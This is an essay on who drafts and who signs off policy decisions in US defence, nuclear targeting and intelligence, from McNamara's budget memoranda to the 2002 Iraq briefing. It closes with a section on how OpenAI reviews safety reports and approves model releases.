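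Either programme would save many American lives if the Soviet Union did not respond, but McNamara assumed that it would. His staff estimated that the Soviets could offset the smaller programme with 200 mobile missiles costing about $10 billion over ten years, and the larger with 650 costing about $20 billion. The United States would then have spent heavily and ended up roughly where it began. He explicitly rejected the Chiefs' recommendation, along with their requests for more bomber crews and for decoys to help Polaris missiles get through Soviet defences.

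McNamara and the Chiefs took the issues still in dispute to President Johnson in Austin, Texas, on 6 December 1966. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) list five.

| Issue | Military position | McNamara's position |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Start building a system for 25 cities | Don't deploy, or as a fallback build a thin system |
| New strategic bomber | Begin defining a contract | Develop only engines and electronics that other aircraft could use |
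| New long-range missile | Spend $36 million in the next budget | Spend $19 million |
| Army | Add two active brigades | Keep the planned force |
| Nuclear-powered escort ships | Two for each nuclear carrier | One for each nuclear carrier |

According to the fuller record, *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), Wheeler presented the Chiefs' case for missile defence by reading out McNamara's conclusion and disputing it. The country's senior military officer was arguing from a civilian's text, which is a clear example of drafting authority. Wheeler said that nobody could confidently predict how the Soviets would react, that any reaction would cost them money and complicate their targeting, and that the system might save 30 to 50 million American lives.

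Johnson asked whether the country would be better off if the Soviets did not respond. McNamara agreed that it would, but called it "inconceivable" that they would not. When Johnson asked why he and the Chiefs disagreed, McNamara attributed it less to rational calculation than to the emotional nature of the subject. This was unfair to Wheeler, because the two men disagreed about how the Soviets would behave. Neither cost analysis nor military experience could settle that question, although McNamara could at least cite an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate that supported his forecast.

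The president asked more than once for a middle course. McNamara offered a thin system that would guard against a small Chinese attack, an accidental launch or a limited Soviet threat, and would help protect American missiles. Cyrus Vance, his deputy, warned that the 25-city plan would grow because Congress would face pressure from all the other cities. The notes headed *ABM's* (1967) describe a further meeting in January 1967, where McNamara presented three choices: no system, the thin system or a full one. Wheeler again argued for the Chiefs' plan. That September McNamara announced the thin system, which he justified mainly as a defense against China.

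The other issues took less time. The Chiefs said they could live with $19 million for the new missile. *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Vance) to President Johnson* afterwards set out both the Navy's case on escorts and that of Vance's own side.

Johnson asked three times whether the Chiefs accepted the rest of the budget, and each time they said yes. The admiral who headed the Navy said they had never been so close to the secretary. Two years earlier, McNamara had told Johnson that he and the Chiefs agreed on about 95 per cent of the items, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). That figure probably overstates their agreement, since officers who had lost an argument to McNamara in June had little to gain by reopening it in front of him in December. Still, it means the president had to settle only a handful of questions himself.

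### Better judgement or false precision

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the system in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* They argued that a secretary of defense should choose between explicit alternatives, consider military need and cost together, and have a staff independent of the military services. They also wanted the analysis to be open so that critics could find the assumptions they disputed. When the services planned on their own, they prepared for different wars. Kennedy's budget director had similarly complained in 1961 that the services lacked common assumptions and so held different strategies and views of the enemy.

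Missile numbers are good evidence in the civilian analysts' favour. In 1961 the Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have 850 intercontinental missiles by mid-1964, while the Central Intelligence Agency estimated 200 to 400. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967, and McNamara planned on 900. In 1966, two years after the forecast date, American intelligence counted between 310 and 364 Soviet missiles. The Air Force's plan would have had the country buy well over a thousand extra missiles to match Soviet missiles that did not exist. The more accurate estimate came from the CIA rather than the analysts, but the analysts had no reason to prefer the Air Force's.

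The analysts' military critics said that the numbers looked more exact than they were. LeMay told Kennedy in 1962 that "war is not efficient" and could not be run on computer measurements of efficiency. He had a point, because the detailed arithmetic in the strategic memoranda depended on a goal that nobody had calculated. That goal was to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith themselves described it as a judgement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book.

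The 1966 memorandum also raised the estimated ten-year cost of one proposed interceptor force from $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. In 1961 McNamara had planned to buy 1,150 Skybolts, missiles launched from bombers in flight, and expected them to defeat almost any Soviet defence. He cancelled Skybolt at the end of 1962 after cost increases and failed tests. Later forecasts of Soviet forces were too low rather than too high. McNamara's 1966 range for 1971 stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and Wheeler's upper figure at Austin was 1,100. The arms agreement of 1972 let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers, including some still under construction.

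McNamara admitted uncertainty. In 1961 he gave optimistic, middling and pessimistic results, and rounded the numbers of targets to avoid giving a misleading impression of accuracy. In the 1962 memorandum on conventional forces, he wrote that relatively precise analysis was possible for nuclear forces, but that ground, sea and air forces had to cope with situations nobody could specify exactly. Results for conventional forces also depended heavily on guesses about allies. By his own account, the method was weakest for these forces, where combat experience ought to count most.

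The critics also complained, usually about particular ships and aircraft, that the analysts ignored such experience. In the escort dispute, the Navy wanted ships that could keep up with a nuclear carrier without refuelling, and the analysts asked what else the extra money would buy. Admiral George Anderson, who headed the Navy until 1963, criticised the F-111, a fighter that McNamara wanted the Air Force and Navy to share. Anderson was right, as the Navy's version proved too heavy for carriers and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968, but McNamara had pushed for the shared fighter more than Systems Analysis had.

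Experienced officers did not always agree, however. The Air Force fought hardest for the B-70, a very fast, high-flying bomber that McNamara thought poor value compared with missiles. The head of the Army thought the money might be better spent elsewhere. The Marine commandant, who had won the Medal of Honor in the Pacific, expected the B-70 to be obsolete by the time it entered service. Officers doubted other services' weapons about as readily as the analysts did, but they had reasons not to say so in a joint paper.

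### Vietnam

The Pentagon did not run the Vietnam War through the planning memoranda, and Enthoven and Smith maintained that their office had little say in the war's strategy, although people often blame the civilian analysts for its failure. Poole describes a dispute between the Chiefs, who wanted a swift, hard bombing campaign, and McNamara, who helped Johnson pursue gradually increasing pressure and took part in choosing targets. That dispute was about who should make decisions in a war, so it offers little evidence about who should draft a five-year plan for missiles.

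The Vietnam War disrupted the planning system, whose yearly cycle of drafts and comments could not keep pace with wartime decisions. In July 1965 Johnson raised the number of troops in South Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000, and by the end of the year McNamara had approved a build-up to 330,000. The budget estimates were soon useless, and Johnson had to ask Congress for an extra $12.3 billion in January 1966 and for more in each of the following years.

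McNamara's office also wrote draft presidential memoranda on the war itself. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, criticised the May 1967 draft in a note published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*. He thought McNamara was reacting against the Chiefs' position, as McNamara understood it, and had gone "a bit too far". A draft written mainly to answer an opponent may not describe the best available choice.

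The most important of these papers came after the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam that began at the end of January 1968. Wheeler returned from Saigon with a request for about 206,000 more troops. Johnson asked Clark Clifford, who was about to replace McNamara, to lead a quick review. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, trace how the paper's text changed over the next few days.

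Civilians in International Security Affairs wrote the main draft, with supporting papers from Systems Analysis and other agencies. By 1 March they had a paper that challenged the whole strategy. They argued that even the full reinforcement would not drive the enemy out, and proposed that American troops concentrate on protecting populated areas instead of hunting the enemy in the countryside. Wheeler was appalled and objected that the fighting would move closer to the towns and kill more civilians, and that a static defence would let the enemy mass its forces nearby.

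The group then rewrote the paper over a weekend. The version that reached Johnson on 4 March recommended sending about 22,000 troops soon, calling up reserves and putting off a decision on the rest. It replaced the new strategy with a proposal for further study. The Pentagon Papers conclude that the group could have changed course but continued, rather haltingly, in the same direction.

In less than a week, the civilians had produced the kind of compromise they disliked in the Chiefs' papers. They wrote the first draft but could not keep their main argument in it once a powerful critic objected with the deadline days away. Two papers, one from Wheeler and one from the civilians, might have served the president better.

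The cautious text still had an effect, because it made delay the default for most of the troops. Over the following weeks Clifford turned against escalation and argued against it to Johnson in person. Johnson never sent the large reinforcement. On 31 March he restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again. The American force reached 549,500, 24,500 more than he had approved the previous summer.

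### The services get the first draft back

Melvin Laird became defense secretary under President Nixon in January 1969 and ended the draft presidential memoranda that year. Wainstein reproduces the calendar of the system that replaced them. The Chiefs would submit a strategy in October. In January the secretary would tell each service roughly how much money it could expect in each of the next five years, and in March he would issue firmer figures. The Chiefs would recommend forces within those limits in April. In May each service would submit its own detailed programme. The secretary would circulate draft decisions by mid-July, hear objections, and finish by the end of August.

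The services therefore regained the authority to draft plans for their own forces, but only after the secretary had set the budget limits. Because officers knew the total in advance, they could no longer settle every dispute by giving everyone more, which had been the worst fault of the old joint plan. Officials also expected the final round of decisions to take six to eight weeks, compared with about four months under McNamara, because the limits would already have forced the services to choose.

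The analysts no longer wrote the first draft, but they kept the power to question what others wrote. Systems Analysis still reviewed the Chiefs' strategy, and the secretary's office still wrote the decision papers on which the services commented. An analyst who wanted fewer ships now had to find fault with the Navy's programme instead of starting from a different number.

Wainstein, writing in early 1970, thought nobody could judge the results before mid-1971. He found morale much better. Laird or his deputy answered every paper the Chiefs sent, which previous secretaries had not always done. The Chiefs also had to be more careful, because they could no longer count on a civilian to reject a recommendation they had made only to satisfy one of the services. The early signs were mixed. In the autumn of 1969 the Chiefs had refused to divide a budget cut among the services, a kind of choice they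 were supposed to make under the new system.

He suggested giving the Chiefs an analytic group of their own, perhaps directly under the chairman. He expected that without one, the secretary would turn to somebody else for the comparisons, as McNamara had. He also wanted Joint Staff officers to have more than 48 hours for the flimsy, and the services to be able to comment on early drafts without having to agree.

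Much of Laird's arrangement lasted. For decades, the services continued to write their own programmes for civilian analysts to review. Systems Analysis became Program Analysis and Evaluation in the 1970s, and Congress turned that office into Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation in 2009. The Chiefs' committee changed more sharply in 1986, when Congress made the chairman the principal military adviser in his own right and put the Joint Staff under him. He could then send the secretary a recommendation that not all the services had agreed to.

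## Transfers in White House policy, nuclear targeting and intelligence

McNamara's memoranda on forces always led to a decision, because the president had to send Congress a budget every January. No such deadline forced the government to finish a statement of its overall strategy. Under President Kennedy, officials in the State Department and the Pentagon worked on one for almost three years, but he never approved it.

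### A strategy paper that nobody signed

President Eisenhower's *Basic National Security Policy* set out the country's aims and how it meant to use its armed forces. Officials from several departments drafted such papers on a Planning Board, and the president then discussed them in the National Security Council (NSC), his formal committee on foreign and military policy. The board told its members to set their departments' interests aside. Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary, doubted that they did and recalled that the board's work strongly reflected the State Department's views, according to a discussion among former officials that Daalder and Destler published as *The Nixon Administration National Security Council* (1999).

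A Senate subcommittee had attacked this machinery as too slow, and Kennedy dismantled much of it. The NSC met 123 times from 1958 to 1960 but only 49 times in the next three years. Kennedy still ordered a new version of the basic policy in February 1961, and the State Department's Office of the Historian describes what happened to it in *Summary of Print Volume VIII*.

The Pentagon's International Security Affairs office drafted the military sections by May and proposed that the United States first respond to a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons. The White House liked this but wanted to delay using nuclear weapons even longer, and the secretary of state wanted more conventional forces. The Joint Chiefs submitted their own draft and warned that "an overly inhibited" policy could weaken "the offensive spirit". McNamara reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth "six-eight weeks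 of arguing inside the Pentagon".

State Department planners kept drafting, and their December 1961 version was 85 pages long and apparently never left the department. Walt Rostow, who took over the planning staff around then, produced drafts of 193 pages in February 1962 and 285 pages in March. Kennedy read the February draft and, according to his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it "quite a good paper" on which everyone should comment.

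Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought the March draft gave too much weight to military power, while the Joint Chiefs wanted more about the power to defeat an enemy. Bundy doubted that anyone could get agreement on such a comprehensive document, or the president's clear approval of it. Then somebody leaked drafts to the press, and Rostow had to defend himself in Congress against the charge of being too soft on communism.

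In January 1963 Kennedy cancelled Eisenhower's paper without replacing it, and officials had to look for policy in major statements by the president and the cabinet. General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the basic policy should be unwritten, like the British constitution. Rostow was still sponsoring a new draft that November.

Rostow had staff, time and a president who read his work sympathetically, but nobody needed to sign his draft. Without a signed policy, each department carried on as before, which all of them could accept and which suited Bundy's staff particularly well. Bundy said that anyone could work out the actual policy on a country by adding up what the president had approved or by asking the White House staff how the president felt. Rostow replied that a written policy would give officials a chance to argue about fundamentals and would inform people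 who never met the leaders.

McNamara filled part of the gap with a budget paper, his first Draft Presidential Memorandum, in September 1961. It proposed that American retaliation should begin with Soviet forces instead of cities, and new instructions for the nuclear war plan largely followed it. Military planners received this strategy while the people assigned to write the strategy were still collecting comments.

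### Kissinger takes control of the agenda

President Johnson gave the State Department more authority in 1966 by having its officials chair the committees that coordinated foreign policy between departments. These committees could decide a matter unless a member appealed to a higher level. The official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997* calls the results mixed. Johnson also settled many major questions with a few advisers at Tuesday lunches that had no formal agenda. An officer who worked for the defense secretary recalled that the secretary sometimes learned the topics only three or four hours beforehand.

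In December 1968, Henry Kissinger, the Harvard professor Richard Nixon chose as national security adviser, proposed a different system. The documents are in the Office of the Historian's *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972* (2006). A member of Kissinger's staff later credited the plan to Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official.

Under the plan, the departments would still write most of the papers, and assistant secretaries of state would still chair the regional groups that prepared them. But the papers would go to a Review Group under Kissinger, which would check the facts and make sure all realistic options were included. Kissinger would also order studies and, after consulting others, set the NSC's agenda. The State Department would therefore lose control over which questions it answered and when a paper was ready for the president.

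State Department officials objected, arguing that they had the experienced staff and that the NSC should mainly hear appeals when departments disagreed. Kissinger gave Nixon a summary of their case with a rebuttal attached. He argued that diplomats were good at smoothing over differences, which was the wrong skill for presenting choices, and that a president who wanted to control policy had to control the process for making it. Elliot Richardson, the incoming under secretary of state, rewrote the plan to make the secretary of state an equal partner in setting the agenda.

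Melvin Laird, the incoming defense secretary, feared a "closed loop" in which one adviser controlled what intelligence reached the president and which studies got done. Kissinger later wrote that Laird really wanted only a place for the CIA director at NSC meetings and the right to propose studies, and got both. Nixon rejected almost all of Richardson's changes on 13 January 1969 and put the system into effect on the day he took office.

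Former officials described Kissinger's system to Daalder and Destler. Samuel Lewis, a diplomat who served under Johnson and Nixon, said that requests for studies had been two or three sentences long under Johnson and became long and elaborate under Kissinger. Philip Odeen, who joined the NSC staff in 1971, chaired three or four committees and said that the staff had to "drive and dominate" them. Winston Lord, another member of the staff, thought Kissinger made the early flood of requests both to get serious analysis and to keep the departments too busy to interfere.

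Lord said the State Department suspected, with some reason, that the staff always put a cover note with its own views on top of a department's paper, and that Kissinger then added more. Such a note can make drafting authority much less valuable, because a busy president may read only the note and not the options the department wrote.

Halperin thought the system worked well for nine to twelve months and then broke down. The number of NSC meetings fits this account, falling from 36 in 1969 to 21 in 1970, 11 in 1971 and three in 1972. Nixon and Kissinger handled their main priorities, which Lord listed as Vietnam, the Soviet Union and China, in secret and largely without the departments. This let them move fast and avoid leaks, but it also meant almost nobody could point out a mistake.

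Daalder and Destler credit the period with the opening to China, arms agreements with the Soviet Union and a flawed peace in Vietnam. These achievements are weak evidence for Halperin's design, since Kissinger pursued the most important of them outside it. Kissinger also managed the debate while pushing his own policies, the combination that Alexander George warned against. Goodpaster remembered Eisenhower having a related worry that if the same people handle policy and operations, operations will crowd out policy.

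Kissinger had less success with the Pentagon. The White House set up a Defense Program Review Committee to gain influence over the military budget, which caused friction, according to the Office of the Historian. Lord thought the staff never got control of the budget, because Laird was a better bureaucratic fighter than anyone at the State Department. Laird's department also had the advantage of producing the detailed figures, which control over agendas could not remove.

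### Who writes a nuclear war plan

Civilians had an even harder time with the plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs approved a statement of what an attack should achieve. Officers at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, then chose the targets and assigned a weapon to each. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1991) found the same basic division still in place two decades later.

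The first plan, which took effect in 1961, called for a single massive strike. McNamara's civilians changed the instructions, and the officers produced a plan with five options. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, gives the approximate size of each option in 1971. A "pre-emptive" strike was one the president would order on warning that a Soviet attack was about to begin.

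| Option | Weapons | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive, against nuclear forces and command centres outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive, also against other military sites outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive, also against nuclear forces in cities and against industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory, against all military targets outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory, against all the categories above | 4,000 | 6,400 |

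Even the smallest attack option available to a president used about three quarters as many weapons as the largest. The president could withhold strikes on particular places, such as Moscow or the whole of Poland, but the attack would still have been enormous.

The plan also lasted longer than the thinking behind it. In 1962 McNamara began to abandon the idea of attacking Soviet forces first, and by 1966 he put assured destruction first in his budget memoranda. Yet the basic options stayed the same until the mid-1970s, and their first task was still to destroy nuclear forces. In 1971 a study for Kissinger's committee found that American weapons couldn't destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force. Civilians and the Chiefs shared the blame for this mismatch with the officers in Omaha. Civilians had written the original instructions, and neither they nor the Chiefs had changed them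 much since.

Nixon and Kissinger's first briefing on the nuclear war plan, a week after the inauguration, startled them. Kissinger asked for smaller options that a president might use. The Joint Chiefs answered that the plan was fine and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memo and sent it to an aide. In July 1969 he asked for another study. The study's conclusion was that American command centres could not both survive and direct a limited nuclear war.

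Kissinger made headway only after Pentagon officials began their own study in 1972 under John Foster, the department's research director. An interagency group followed in 1973. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the group found that the smallest option in recent versions of the plan still used 2,500 warheads and that no national policy document gave objectives for limited attacks. A memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* states that there had been no presidential guidance on planning for a nuclear conflict and that the Joint Chiefs had developed the only national options.

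In early 1974 Nixon ordered a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options". That April, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger issued detailed instructions in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy* (1974). Civilians had now written guidance for the kind of plan they wanted. An official Carter-era assessment, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, called Nixon's order a major advance in giving civilian leaders a chance to take part in nuclear planning.

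They made limited use of it. Burr calls the Pentagon's attempt to produce the new options "not altogether successful". Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written histories of nuclear strategy, said in an interview carried by the Michigan public broadcaster WKAR that Strategic Air Command had become almost autonomous. Secrecy was so strict that even people working for the Joint Chiefs in Washington did not fully understand what the planners in Omaha were doing.

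### Civilians read the plan

Guidance that asks only for a high probability of destroying each target leaves planners to decide what counts as high, and that decision can change how many weapons they need. Suppose that each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. Two warheads then have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it, and three have a 99.2 per cent chance. A planner who wants to be 95 per cent sure needs two warheads for each target, and one who wants to be 99 per cent sure needs three, or 50 per cent more.

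Civilians were not able to examine such choices closely until the late 1980s. An Arms Control Association review of Kaplan's book *The Bomb* traces the first effective cuts in the plan to the Reagan administration and credits Frank Miller, a Pentagon official, and a group of civilian colleagues. Their largest review ran from 1989 to 1991 under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. They compared the guidance with the list of targets rather than only rewriting the guidance.

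Some of the targets were hard to justify. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* that the list included reserve airstrips and alternative command posts with nobody in them. Planners had assigned four or more weapons to some underground command centres and had required a needlessly high probability of destruction. The list also included steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia, although those countries were no longer Soviet allies.

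The reviewers proposed removing 2,000 or more targets, according to the newspaper's editorial *Dr. Strangelove Takes a Break*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon had cut the number of targets by more than a third between 1989 and January 1992. The Soviet army's withdrawal from Eastern Europe and the end of the Warsaw Pact accounted for only about 10 per cent of the targets. Officials made the other cuts by interpreting the president's guidance more realistically and counting fallout and other damage beyond the blast.

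This is strong evidence that writing guidance gives little control over a plan that somebody else writes. Much of the cut came from reading existing guidance differently, so better guidance alone would probably not have achieved it. How the planners understood their job also matters. The GAO explained that the targeting process was mainly meant to find the best use for existing weapons, not to determine how many the country needed, so officers with thousands of warheads to assign had a strong reason to find targets for them.

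But guidance did have some effect. McNamara's instructions turned one option into five, and without the 1974 order the later reviewers would have had less to compare the plan with. They also worked at an unusually good time, when the Cold War was ending and an arms treaty was about to reduce the number of weapons. According to the newspaper's editorial, senior military leaders had asked for the review, which suggests that at least some officers wanted smaller target lists too.

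The planners kept drafting the war plan and recovered much of their influence. Strategic Command, which replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992, supplied detailed studies of how many weapons the country needed. The Nautilus Institute's *Matrix of Deterrence* (2015) argues that these studies helped the command contain the push for disarmament in a 1994 government review of nuclear policy. Civilians have to keep reading a war plan to control it, but very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read this one, and fewer understood how officers turned a president's instructions into lists of warheads.

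### Team B

In intelligence, the professional staff are the analysts who study secret reports. During the Cold War, analysts at the CIA and other agencies wrote a yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By the mid-1970s, critics thought these estimates understated the Soviet threat. They had some grounds, since forecasts in the 1960s had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

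A board of outsiders that advised the president on intelligence proposed giving a rival group the same secret data that the CIA's analysts used. William Colby, the CIA director, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

Three outside teams examined Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The name *Team B* usually refers to the team on strategic aims, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members included Paul Nitze, whose Pentagon office had drafted military sections of Kennedy's unfinished policy paper. The organisers deliberately picked people with a more pessimistic view of the Soviet Union than the CIA's. Team B wrote a competing estimate, but the agencies kept the authority to write the official one.

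Pipes's team argued that the analysts counted weapons and then assumed that Soviet leaders thought about them as Americans did. The team wanted the analysts to pay more attention to Soviet history and military writing, which it read as evidence that Soviet leaders intended to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The team's argument about method was reasonable, but many of its resulting estimates were badly wrong.

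| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | About 235 |
| Detecting submarines without sound | The Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system | No sign of an effective one |
| Military spending | The economy was unlikely to restrain the build-up soon | The CIA found in 1983 that growth had slowed to about 2 per cent a year after 1976 |
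| Soviet aims | Leaders sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war | Officers prepared to fight one, but many doubted that anyone could win |

In its submarine estimate, for example, the team treated the lack of evidence for a new detection system as a hint that the Soviet Union had hidden one. This reasoning was flawed because no finding could have counted against it.

Team B's claims about Soviet aims have more support. Archives opened after the Cold War show that the Soviet Union and its allies planned for heavy use of nuclear weapons in a European war. But former Soviet officers told American interviewers in the early 1990s that their leaders had feared nuclear war and regarded it as a catastrophe. The war plans alone do not show that those leaders expected to gain from one.

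The exercise took a few months, and the official estimate of December 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones. How far Team B caused this is still disputed, because the analysts were already becoming more worried. If it did influence them, it pushed them in the wrong direction, since a 1989 CIA review found that official estimates since the mid-1970s had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. Team B was correcting a mistake from the 1960s that the analysts had already stopped making.

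The contest was also uneven. In one debate, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to face famous and experienced opponents, who won easily. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Team B represented only one side of expert opinion. A second team of outsiders with a milder view of the Soviet Union would have made the contest a better test of the official estimate.

### The Iraq briefing of 2002

Team B's readers at least knew they were reading a rival estimate. In 2002, officials in the Pentagon's policy office gave the White House an alternative analysis of intelligence on Iraq, and intelligence professionals had much less opportunity to respond to it than they had with Team B.

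After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) were examining whether Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda. In January 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, asked Douglas Feith's policy office to look into the same question. Wolfowitz and Feith's staff suspected the agencies were too quick to assume that Iraq's secular government and religious extremists would never cooperate.

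The Pentagon's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, described the events at a 2007 hearing, which the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). On 25 July 2002 a DIA analyst on loan to the policy office wrote a paper called "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". A senior DIA analyst reviewed its 26 points in August and disagreed with more than half. By then the policy staff had turned the material into a briefing for Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, who told them to show it to the CIA director, George Tenet.

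Tenet called the briefing useful when he saw it on 15 August, but he later told investigators that he had disagreed with it and was trying to end the meeting politely. Five days later, intelligence analysts and the policy staff discussed a CIA report on Iraq and terrorism. The analysts offered to footnote the policy staff's disagreements, but the staff declined, saying that it was not their place to footnote an intelligence report. In September the policy staff briefed the deputy national security adviser without making the changes discussed at the August meeting.

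The briefing claimed a "mature symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The CIA and DIA disavowed any such relationship, according to the inspector general's full report, which the Office of Senator Carl Levin (2007) quoted after it was declassified. The briefing also listed as a "known contact" a Prague meeting between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohammed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers. The consensus among the intelligence agencies was that nobody could verify this meeting, and Gimble told the senators that it was later shown not to have happened.

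Gimble found that the work was legal and that Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorised it, but called it inappropriate. In his view, the staff had done intelligence work and given senior officials conclusions without clearly showing where the agencies disagreed.

Feith's office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, rejected almost all of this in its *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). It said that Wolfowitz had ordered an aide and two of the office's staff to criticise the agencies' work, that the briefing was always marked as a draft, and that Feith had never adopted it as the office's view. It also denied that the Office of Special Plans, a unit the press often blamed, had done the work. The office argued that if the assignment was improper, the inspector general should have criticised the leaders who gave it.

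This last point is fair, because a defense secretary is entitled to ask for a second opinion, and the inspector general's draft had accepted that the secretary could rearrange such duties. The office was also right that the agencies could benefit from hard questions. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found that policymakers' questions improved some CIA reports, although Gimble understood the changes in this case to be minor. The professionals' own estimates of Iraq's weapons programmes were seriously wrong, partly because they had trusted a source known as Curveball.

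The office was less convincing when it argued that the briefing did not contradict the agencies. It quoted Tenet's statement to Congress that there was "solid reporting of senior level contacts" between Iraq and al-Qaeda over a decade, but contacts can fall far short of cooperation, and neither proves a mature relationship.

It also argued that the people who heard the briefing obviously knew that it differed from the agencies' view. They probably did, since one slide described "fundamental problems" with how the agencies assessed the evidence. But the slide gave only the policy staff's explanation of the disagreement, and the agencies had no notice that the White House would see it. Gimble found that the briefing had three versions, so Tenet's chance to comment on one of them did not cover the one the White House saw.

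In his draft report, the inspector general recommended that whenever the policy office disagreed with the intelligence agencies' consensus, it should state that consensus and explain why it disagreed. The office objected that it would have to check every policy paper with the agencies. That could slow routine work. But for a briefing on a possible reason for war, the staff already had the DIA's written objections in August, and summarising them on a page would have taken very little time.

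## How AI companies draft and sign off release decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the steps a model goes through before release. The chief executive has the final say at OpenAI and shares it with one other officer at Anthropic. The companies differ more in what the chief executive receives before deciding, who can intervene afterwards and who can change the rules.

### Reports and recommendations at OpenAI

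Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on a new model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers each way the model could cause severe harm, the protection against that harm, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains.

OpenAI did not specify in the framework which staff write these reports. The first version, from 2023, set up a dedicated Preparedness team, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. That team probably does much of the writing.

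Whoever writes a safety report makes choices that can affect the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from four tests of the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI based the threshold for each test on how well human experts had done. Astra refused some of the questions, so its score depends on how the writer counts refusals.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
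|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two tests on the first count and three on the second. OpenAI used the second count, which is more cautious because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. It also suspected that two of the three tests had become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution. That seems sensible, but a less cautious author could have written just as truthfully that Astra had passed only two of the four tests, one of them probably out of date.

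The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that deeper investigation is needed. It then reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger protections or a more limited release. If the members disagree, the chair decides what the group recommends.

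The group decides a few matters itself. It approves the accounts of how each kind of harm could happen, and it decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework. The second decision matters because a model outside the framework doesn't need either report.

OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations about releases. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a decision. OpenAI expects the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. A busy leader is more likely to listen to such recommendations, but this expectation also gives the group a reason to ask for less than it thinks necessary.

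### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that its board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major releases and has the authority to delay one until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee can also demand reports from management and review management's decisions.

But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so the chief executive's decision stands if the committee does nothing. The committee's power to delay is therefore useful only if it hears about a problem early enough, and much of its information comes from the managers whose decision it might delay.

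The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each proposed change, and leadership then decides, as it would for a release. A change doesn't need the board's approval, but the board can reverse it. A leader who finds a threshold inconvenient can therefore override the group's advice on one model or change the threshold for all models.

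The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are demanding, but the people who decide whether they are met are also the ones who want to release a model.

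OpenAI added a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer one covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI also has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning, which gives a later reviewer a specific reason to reopen the decision.

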